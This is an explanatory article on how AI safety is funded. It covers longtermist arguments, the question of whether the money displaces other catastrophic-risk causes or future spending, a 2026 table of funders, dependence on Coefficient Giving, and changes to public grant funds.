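# AI safety and longtermist money: competition between causes and the timing of spending

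## What is the worry about AI safety and longtermist money?

AI safety is the technical, policy and field-building work that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical part, alignment research, tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Charitable donors fund much of this work. Many of the largest give because they want the long-run future to go well, which is equally a reason to fund work on pandemics and nuclear war. Because the field has grown rapidly, these donors face two questions. One is whether funding AI safety reduces work on other threats to the long-run future. The other is whether donors would do more good by investing the money and spending it later, nearer to the arrival of the most powerful systems.

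### Longtermism and its causes

These donations are based on longtermism. In *'Longtermism'* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill defines it as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that this is *the* key priority.

The argument for it rests on the size of the future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best short-term charities that help people save about four lives for that sum. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that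 the argument holds for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. But the dispute over money is mostly among people who do accept it, and on their premises, moving even a modest sum from a better use to a worse one looks like an enormous loss.

Longtermists use the word "cause" for a problem on which money or work might change the long-run future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes two dangers from AI: a system far more capable than people might seize control for its own ends, or an authoritarian leader might use such a system to make his rule permanent. Pandemics are another cause, because progress in synthetic biology may soon let someone design a virus that is very contagious and very lethal. A donor can respond by funding a group such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, a donor might pay for research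 on how to make an accidental launch less likely. Work on society's resilience prepares for disasters that prevention fails to stop, for example through trials of crops that could grow in a nuclear winter. Research on priorities compares all these efforts to help later donors choose better. The list is not fixed, and Greaves and colleagues also include climate change.

### A few donors, and the next dollar

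AI safety gets far more money from Coefficient Giving than from any other funder. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave the field about $409 million in 2025, by the rough count in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The next-largest entry for that year is about a seventh of that. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), the donor adviser Jack Lewars proposes testing whether a field depends too much on one funder by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if that funder withdrew. He finds that across causes the answer is often no. Lewars acknowledges that he would gain from there being more large funders, but Manifund's figures also suggest that AI safety depends heavily on one.

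This concentration matters because Coefficient Giving makes grants in about a dozen causes. When its staff and donors decide how much to give to AI safety, they may also be deciding how much to give to other causes.

That decision depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average good done by all the dollars before it. Greaves and MacAskill's figures on asteroids show how much the two can differ. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids on course for the Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calculates, using its main estimate of future population, that every $100 spent on the survey was worth 500 million future lives. Finding the remaining very large asteroids would cost up to another $1.2 billion, and every $100 of that would be worth about 300,000 lives. The further search might still be an excellent use of money,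 but its return per dollar would be less than a thousandth of the earlier one.

Asteroids are an extreme case of diminishing returns, where each extra dollar spent on a cause in a given year tends to do less good than the one before. Greaves and MacAskill expect this because projects differ in how much they achieve per dollar, and a sensible donor funds the best ones first. If the first alignment grant of the year goes to the most promising team, the hundredth goes to a weaker one. So a donor can believe that AI is by far the greatest danger and still have reason to give the next dollar to another cause.

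### Displacement between causes and over time

A small group of donors supplies most longtermist money, and a large part of it goes to AI safety. This raises the serious worry that AI safety's growth leaves humanity less protected against other catastrophes, and will later leave AI safety itself short of money when it is most needed. The argument is that the field's best projects already have funding, so its next dollar does less good than a dollar for a neglected cause would. Nuclear security is the obvious candidate. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 post on giving within effective altruism (EA), describes it as getting almost nothing from that movement, which many of these donors come from. The worry about timing is that current spending uses up capital that donors may need far more in a few years, when people have to make decisions about very powerful AI quickly.

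The charge contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first, displacement between causes, is that AI safety takes money or people from other causes, such as biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics). The second, displacement over time, is that AI safety uses money or people now that would otherwise be available later.

The claim about time depends on a crucial period, a limited time in which money or work affects the long-run future far more than it would before or after. Greaves and colleagues give the example of the period before advanced AI is widely deployed, and they suggest that longtermists could save money in a fund that pays out when such an opportunity comes. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill defines one time as more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to a fellow longtermist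 living then, who must spend it on direct work rather than invest it.

MacAskill's later paper *Are we living at the hinge of history?* describes two views of history on which this century, or one soon to come, would be such a time. On the "Time of Perils" view, humanity faces an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. On the "Value Lock-in" view, the values that prevail in the coming period will last for a very long time. MacAskill found strong arguments that this century might be unusually influential, but not strong enough to make it likely that we live at the hinge of history. The recent dispute concerns a much shorter period, an intelligence explosion, which is a burst of very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. In July 2026, he and Tom Davidson, both researchers at the research group Forethought, discussed the case for spending most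 philanthropic money during such a period. Forethought published their conversation as *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*.

The same dollar can be involved in both kinds of displacement. A donor who gives it to alignment research today could have given it to biosecurity today, or invested it and given the proceeds to either field in, say, five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dollar does 10 units of good in alignment now and 12 in biosecurity now, and that invested money doubles in five years, when each dollar will do 8 units of good in alignment and 5 in biosecurity. Saving for alignment then yields 16 units, the best of the four options. Giving to alignment today does 6 units less good than that, and 2 less than giving to biosecurity today. These shortfalls can't be added to make a loss of 8, because the dollar could have gone to only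 one place. A critic who blames AI safety both for everything biosecurity lost this year and for everything a later year will lack may be counting the same money twice.

Displacement, however, depends on what the donor *would* have done. Saving is the best alternative in the example, but a donor who never saves would have given the dollar to biosecurity, so the actual loss is 2.

The remedies for the two kinds of displacement can also conflict. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that hosts many of these debates, one commenter argued that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise sharply close to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Resilience therefore has to be in place well before then, and work on it has to start early because researchers need time to grow plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and engineers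 need time to build pilot factories. If the commenter is right, later funding can't fully make up for money diverted from resilience to alignment this year. That is also a reason to spend faster, whereas someone worried about the crucial period would usually advise spending more slowly.

### Money that would not otherwise have come

The supply of longtermist money may well not be fixed, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. A field that becomes prominent can attract donors, staff and governments that no other longtermist cause would have reached. Its growth then takes little from those causes and may even help them.

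People in the field have expected this for some time. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, an older post written when good applicants were going without grants, predicted that more researchers and funders would come as alignment went mainstream, though the funders might come later. More recently, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a platform for AI safety donors, predicted billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, newly persuaded donors and growing foundations. The founders have an interest in predicting many donors, but Manifund's list of funders gives them some support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled fund for alignment research whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Those companies seem unlikely to fund nuclear diplomacy instead.

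Some of the new money may instead go from AI to a neighbouring cause. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made defence against biological threats part of its programme on AI resilience, though by November 2026 it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. And a machine-learning engineer who leaves a software company to work on AI safety does not take a worker away from pandemic prevention.

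However, new funds sometimes draw on existing donors. In 2026 Moskovitz became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until then had distributed the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform announced that July. Manifund warns that some sums may appear more than once in its tables for this sort of reason. Counting funds or adding up their totals will therefore overstate how many outside donors have arrived.

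Spending now can also make later spending more effective, which is a similar reply to the worry that it displaces later spending. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust, so grants made now create opportunities for later grants.

### What has to be true

The whole worry holds only if the money is interchangeable, other causes would do more good with an extra dollar, and a dollar is worth more later than now. Diverting money from other causes can be harmful even if later dollars aren't worth more, and spending money now instead of later can be harmful even if other causes are no better than AI safety. Both harms require that the money could really have gone elsewhere.

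Donors vary a great deal in how interchangeable they consider causes. Coefficient Giving, which funds a dozen causes, is the most likely to move money between them. Even there, a dollar given to AI safety might otherwise have gone to global health or farm animals, so the loss would fall on those causes rather than on a longtermist one. The Astralis Foundation pools donations specifically for making advanced AI secure and beneficial, and its donors may have no second cause in mind. Moral views also limit substitution. On a person-affecting view, making people's lives good has value but creating more good lives does not, so human extinction may not be so great a loss. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the case for AI work largely survives this objection, because in many of the scenarios they fear, a vast population exists either way and AI affects how well it lives. A donor with a person-affecting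 view therefore has much less reason to treat preventing extinction from pandemics or asteroids as a substitute for AI work.

The displacement rate is the share of each extra AI safety dollar that would otherwise have gone to another longtermist cause. If the rate is 40%, each new dollar for AI safety takes 40 cents from the other causes. Supposing the remaining 60 cents would otherwise have done nothing for the long-run future, the growth of AI safety does net harm only if a marginal dollar in the other causes does more than two and a half times as much good as one in AI safety. Partial displacement is therefore a much weaker objection than total displacement, under which the growth would do net harm if a marginal dollar did even slightly more good in the other causes.

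Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 estimates strongly favoured AI safety over pandemic preparedness. On their main population figure, $100 for AI safety was worth a trillion lives, 5,000 times the 200 million for pandemic preparedness. Both estimates are weak evidence. Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the AI figure, and the pandemic figure assumes a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems in general, which is a very expensive way to prevent extinction. Both figures are also averages over a large programme, but the argument depends on the value of the next dollar. They date from a time when, as Greaves and MacAskill wrote, work on AI was extremely neglected. Diminishing returns must have narrowed any gap since then, unless good new projects appeared as fast as the money did. For a while, the projects may have appeared faster. *Updates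 on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reported in 2024 that opportunities in AI safety had multiplied while donors had less to give, and inferred that the next grant had become more valuable.

Patient philanthropy means investing donations in order to give a larger sum later. Its attraction is compound growth. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's hinge paper, $1 that grows at 5% a year becomes $17,000 after 200 years. If the money doubles before the crucial period, saving is better than spending now as long as each dollar then does more than half as much good as a dollar today.

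Several writers doubt that it will. *We need unhobbled donors* argues for faster giving because a dollar in 2026 buys things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, such as influence on politicians while they are still forming their positions on AI. Manifund adds that other donors who expect powerful AI already hold AI shares, so their fortunes will grow along with the patient donor's and the saved money will join a far larger pool. If AI safety also attracts many new donors from outside, as hoped, both halves of the worry weaken, because less of the field's money would otherwise have gone to biosecurity and a dollar saved for the crucial period will be worth less by then.

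## How much money does AI safety receive, and from whom?

AI safety used to be a very small charitable field. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the field spent about $9 million in 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. These estimates include different things, so they give only a rough idea of growth, but the field is clearly much larger now. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, over sixty times the 2017 figure, and the entries for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

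### FTX and the money that never came

In February 2022 the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill was one of the five people who ran it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future Fund*, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. In a public update, Future Fund staff said their main aim for 2022 was to test new ways to give money at scale. One was regranting, in which people outside the fund received budgets to give away on its behalf.

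By 1 September 2022, the FTX Future Fund's staff had committed over $160 million and its regrantors over $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). By one outside count, about $32 million of this was given or promised to AI safety between February and August, including $5 million for the research assistant Elicit and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. That is more than two-thirds of the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave to AI safety in all of 2023.

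FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their letter, which warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. According to the Forum entry, the fund made around $100 million in grants during its existence, about half of what it had committed by September, though the two figures may not count the same things. Organisations that had hired people on the strength of promised grants had to find the salaries elsewhere, while other large funders were reconsidering their plans. Many recipients also had to return donations made after 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

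Since then, longtermist donors have had good reason not to count promised wealth as money. The Future Fund's budget depended on one company, so all its grantees faced the same risk at once, however good their work was. Funders now sound more careful. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, describes preparations for many new donors but warns that it is unclear how much money will arrive, or when. The same caution applies to pledges of AI company shares.

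### From shortage to a billion dollars a year

For two years after FTX's collapse, the field grew faster than its funding. Benjamin Todd described this gap in late 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which initially planned to give out $5 million to $15 million in that round. It gave out over $19 million, but good applicants still got less than they needed.

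Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Part of the reason, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), was that more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier to run, so the field was now short of funding and skilled people rather than promising research directions. Coefficient issued a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approvals, and raised its technical team's giving from $46 million to $157 million in a year.

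In 2026 it committed much more, as its staff came to expect transformative AI sooner. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to the same AI portfolio within the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than the about $336 million that, by one outside count, Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in all its early years combined.

### The main funders in 2026

The table below is based on Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. The 2025 values are best guesses from public information, and the 2026 values are expectations.

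| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
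| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mixed |
| **Sum, including overlaps** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | |

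The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund when that fund closed in August 2026.

The 2025 estimate for Coefficient is the sum of two public lists of grants, one from its fund for transformative AI ($324 million) and one from its fund for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Some of the second fund's grants may have gone to work on risks other than AI. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, but it covers a differently defined set of work, so the two estimates don't conflict.

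The public lists are also late and incomplete. In mid-October 2026 they showed only $287 million for that year, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert safety measures. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of grants across effective altruism, thought the lists might also be missing as much as half of Coefficient's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Counting only public grants therefore tends to underestimate the most recent year and can make growth look like a decline.

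Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is probably for AI alone, although Manifund's profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), also expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. He works at Coefficient, so this is not independent confirmation, but it makes the AI-only reading much more likely.

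Only part of a billion dollars in commitments will fund work in 2026, because some grants cover several years. Redwood's grant covers two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million for three years, and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two. If a funder counts a whole grant in the year it makes the commitment, the total for a year with many long grants will overstate what the field can spend that year, and the totals for later years may understate it.

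#### Expectations and overlaps

Forecasts of giving have proved both too low and too high, sometimes within months. Coefficient's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on track to almost triple. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

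Several of the large 2026 entries rest on similarly weak evidence. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, under a programme that also covers the effects of AI on young people. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since removed. According to a job advertisement, Astralis had raised about $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year. Its website gives no totals.

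Overlaps between funders affect the count of donors more than the total given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have almost doubled its giving between 2025 and 2026, but all the growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's largest donor. He supplied $29 million of the 2026 round, while Tallinn's $34 million was about what the fund had recommended the year before. Similarly, BlueDot makes its own grants but received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons.

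Funders also define AI safety differently. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants using each recipient's website and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. On that basis, about $30 million of the fund's $35 million belongs in the table. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit on its giving across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Trace, Manifund's grants database, relies on guesses for funders that publish no accounts, and it itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

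Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 falls within that range even though the field has grown, so the two estimates must cover different things. It is safe to say that funding in 2025 was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but a more exact figure depends on definitions.

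### Which money could have gone to other longtermist causes?

Only some AI safety donors might otherwise have given to another longtermist cause, so the amount those donors gave is the most that AI safety could have diverted from such causes.

Nearly all the money in the table for 2025 passed through funders with longtermist roots or close ties to them. The clear exception is Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation that gave $10 million to 27 projects and whose wider AI programme is more concerned with beneficial uses of AI and with making it more capable. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund are also outside the longtermist group, or at least can't be assumed to belong to it. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR fund over three to seven years. Together with Schmidt Sciences, these two funders account for about $280 million of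 the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. At most 85% of the 2026 money could therefore have gone to other longtermist causes. The share is probably lower, because not all of the remaining donors would have chosen one.

On the listed figures, about four-fifths of the increase in AI safety funding between 2025 and 2026 comes from the longtermist group, and almost half of it from Coefficient. This is some evidence against the hope that the field grows mainly by attracting outside donors. Other causes may not have lost anything, since a donor can give more to everything at once, but most of the new money could have displaced giving to them.

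Other philanthropy has contributed little so far. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings on AI risk between leading scientists, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page. The first grant came from its budget for special initiatives and the second from its programme on democracy and rights, so neither is likely to have taken money from pandemic prevention.

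Companies provide more money, but it is harder to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one round that gave 11 recipients more than $5 million. The fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, which would put NVIDIA among the larger entries in the table, but researchers can't use computing power to pay salaries.

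Companies also employ safety researchers. An estimate from around 2023 valued this work at $32 million a year across DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied a guess at the number of safety staff at each company by twice a typical salary. It was based on Anthropic having 164 employees in total, so it is far too old to use for 2026, and even for its time it probably left out much of the cost of computing. The totals above exclude this spending. Including it would make AI safety's funding look considerably larger without changing how much was available for other longtermist causes.

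Governments also fund some AI safety work. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety grants over 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy. Two US agencies now jointly run AI Forge, whose latest round offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

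The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund of over £27 million, also mixes public and private money. Its backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the AI companies, but nobody has published how much each gave. Only some of this money might otherwise have gone to another longtermist cause, and outsiders can't tell how much.

### Dependence on one funder

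Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in the table for 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz's personal share was probably lower, because Coefficient also directed over $200 million from other donors that year across all its causes. Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is 54%, or about 56% including Moskovitz's contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Without the uncertain estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

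Individual organisations often depend on one donor even more than the field does. Todd wrote in 2024 that one donor often provided 80% of a group's funding. A list of supporters can hide this dependence. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, thanks five principal supporters for the commitments it secured in 2025 and describes their diversity as a source of independence. Longterm Wiki (2026), which compiles grant records, lists a three-year Coefficient grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million, dated September 2025. If that grant is part of the announced sum, as seems very likely, the other supporters together provided only a small fraction of it. Replacing Coefficient's grant would take about $9.6 million a year, nearly as much as Schmidt Sciences gave to the entire field in 2025.

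Concentrated funding can move quickly. Coefficient first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before approving $10 million for him to set up an institute. A field with many cautious funders might have taken months. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But concentration also leaves much of AI safety to the judgement of a small group. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Coefficient has 43 grant staff on teams focused on AI.

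When such a funder makes a mistake, the rest of the field struggles to make up for it. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. That fund is a small fraction of Coefficient's size, so it could make up for only part of the missing funding.

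Good Ventures' withdrawal from several kinds of work by 2024 was a partial test of what happens when the largest funder changes its mind. It stopped supporting work that included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can have experiences, and organisations in the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that produced much of the early work on AI risk. Todd guessed that many of the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that, in the grant round he took part in, they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win support. These are one participant's estimates, but Coefficient agrees that good opportunities exist outside what Good Ventures will fund. It says it can usually point other donors to grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures'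 marginal AI grants. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it wrote this, so the upper end of that range may be too high.

A second donor can also help a group in ways that more money from the first cannot. A conservative policy group gains credibility from conservative backers, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Many organisations also try to keep any single funder below half of their budget, so a dollar from someone else may allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser says this is one reason groups that Coefficient admires can still be short of funds.

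A complete withdrawal would be far more serious. To replace Coefficient's funding in 2025, the table's other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. Multi-year grants would lessen the impact if Coefficient honoured them. Good Ventures is also a much safer source of money than FTX was. Tuna and Moskovitz have already given away more than $5 billion through it.

When FTX failed, the money disappeared for everything the Future Fund might have supported, including biosecurity projects. If Coefficient instead lost confidence in AI safety, its donors would still have their fortune, and pandemic prevention might receive some of the money that alignment research lost.

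## Has that growth taken money from other longtermist causes?

At Coefficient Giving, biosecurity has received more money as AI safety has grown. Work on nuclear war, resilience and natural threats such as supervolcanoes has done worse, and some longtermist funds that were once open to it now give it almost nothing. AI safety's growth may explain part of this, but these causes never had much longtermist money, and they suffered other setbacks in the same years.

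### A test for harm

Let v(AI) be the marginal value of a dollar given to AI safety, v(other) the marginal value of a dollar given to another longtermist cause, and d the displacement rate. An extra AI safety dollar adds v(AI) and removes d × v(other), so it does net harm only when

d × v(other) > v(AI).

Suppose d is 0.2, so an extra $100 million for AI safety takes $20 million from biosecurity. If a dollar does 1 unit of good in AI safety and 3 in biosecurity, the world gains 100 million units and loses 60 million. The gain and loss are equal at 5 units per biosecurity dollar, so the growth of AI safety does net harm only if a marginal dollar does more than five times as much good in biosecurity. If some of the other $80 million would have paid for malaria nets, a donor who cares about malaria should also subtract the good those nets would have done.

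A donor deciding where to send one more grant faces a different comparison, because the whole grant can go to either cause. Biosecurity is then the better choice if v(other) is even slightly higher than v(AI). So AI safety's growth could have done a great deal of good overall even if its last few million dollars should have gone elsewhere.

The formula also understates the harm to a small cause that loses much of its budget. Taking $20 million from a cause that has $30 million ends good projects as well as weak ones. In one common model of diminishing returns, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending, so it triples when a cause loses two-thirds of its budget. If v(other) is the marginal value before the cut, the total loss in that model is about 65% larger than the formula gives.

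### Why the displacement rate is hard to observe

Nobody can observe d directly, because it depends on the grants that donors would have made if AI safety had not grown. Another cause's budget can rise even when d is above zero. For example, biosecurity might gain $10 million in a year when AI safety gains $100 million, but would have gained $30 million if AI safety had not grown. Biosecurity would then have lost $20 million to AI safety, so d would be 0.2.

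The rate can also be negative. Coefficient Giving (2026) partly justified a call for biosecurity proposals by warning that AI could make it easier for people to pursue new biological weapons. Concern about AI may therefore bring extra money to biosecurity. But advances in AI could lead a donor to give more to both causes even if neither budget affected the other, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show that spending on one increases spending on the other.

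How much AI grants take from other causes depends heavily on how a funder sets its budget. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), twelve people advised a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, on how to distribute $34.92 million. If the total in such a round is fixed, every grant displaces another. But AI work received most of the money, so the strongest applicant left unfunded probably worked on AI too. Even with a fixed budget, an extra AI grant might therefore take only a few cents per dollar from other causes.

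Coefficient Giving's budget seems much more flexible. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its work and says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare this year. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors within effective altruism, notes that Coefficient raised its planned 2026 support for the programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. That increase is larger than the growth in Coefficient's AI giving between 2025 and 2026. A funder with a fixed annual total would have struggled to afford both. Coefficient calls the GiveWell increase a one-off, but the increase suggests that an extra AI dollar in 2026 came mostly out of capital that Coefficient's donors would otherwise have kept. If so, the extra AI spending would reduce the money available in later years rather than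 the money for biosecurity.

Grant records can also hide displacement when organisations switch causes. If a nuclear policy group starts working on AI and keeps its grant, nuclear policy loses money even though no funder has stopped funding a grantee. A database that sorts grants by the recipient's original cause would not show that loss. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified recipients by their work over the previous two years, because many former grantees had recently moved mainly or entirely to AI.

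### Shares and amounts

A cause can receive a falling share of longtermist money and still have more to spend. Coefficient committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September, at least a fivefold increase. Its AI commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Biosecurity's share of the combined total for the two causes has changed little. It was about 15% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, and will be at least 13% in 2026 if AI giving ends the year near $1 billion.

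Given these figures, the displacement rate between the two causes is probably well below 0.2, at least at Coefficient over these two years. Coefficient's AI giving will have grown by roughly $830 million in that time. If a fifth of that would otherwise have gone to biosecurity, biosecurity would have received over $300 million in 2026, more than ten times what it received in 2024. Coefficient's biosecurity staff would have had to find good uses for all of it, and Coefficient already says it lacks grantmakers.

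The record before 2024 is less clear. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) made a quick comparison of Open Philanthropy's grants over about five years and found that AI received more money while the other longtermist areas received about the same. Jacco concluded that the extra money for AI was either new or had come from causes outside longtermism.

One commenter found this hard to reconcile with the shrinking of well-known organisations. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had made large cuts, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also become smaller. Jacco replied that the figures covered only Open Philanthropy and used its own categories. Both accounts could easily be true, because the longtermist grants outside AI in Jacco's main charts were for pandemics and the science that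 supports work on them. Those grants could stay level while small groups working on food or nuclear risk lost their funding.

Figures for other donors show that a cause's share of giving can fall without the cause losing money. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated how money moved through more than 70 organisations that promote or direct effective giving. With Coefficient and GiveWell left out, the amount going to global catastrophic risks stayed at around $100 million in both 2024 and 2025. Its share fell from about 30% to about 20% because total giving through this group rose from about $340 million to $490 million. The shares are rough, and Moore had no figures for some AI funders, including Macroscopic.

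Moore's category includes AI, so if AI's share grew, other risks could have lost money even though the total stayed level at $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is consistent with this. Catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity received about $161,000 in total, less than half a percent of the round. The most generous classification raises that figure to $292,000.

The writer who made that breakdown believes the fund used to give more to nuclear risk and to resilience against many kinds of disaster, but had not analyzed earlier rounds in as much detail. There is good evidence that these causes received almost nothing from the fund in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how far their funding had fallen.

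### The closure of two public funds

In 2026, small donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks lost two established ways to give: EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give effectively, had relied on both since 2023 to distribute donations in this area, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

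#### The Long-Term Future Fund

Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. It could fund any work that might improve the long-term future. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance. For now, it will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI.

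EA Funds says it leaves out the rest because it currently sees fewer opportunities in those areas and its team has little expertise in them. If good projects are scarcer there, extra money may do less good, and the restriction is sensible. The lack of expertise is a weaker reason, because it isn't evidence about how good the projects are. It may also sustain itself, since a fund with no nuclear specialist is less likely to find a promising nuclear project.

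But the new scope is a smaller change than it appears. In August 2025, FJehn asked in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* why the old fund seemed to support only AI, biosecurity and some community projects. A fund manager confirmed that it rarely funded anything outside AI and biosecurity, and added that even biosecurity grants had recently been relatively rare. The fund also made occasional grants for forecasting and for research on overall strategy.

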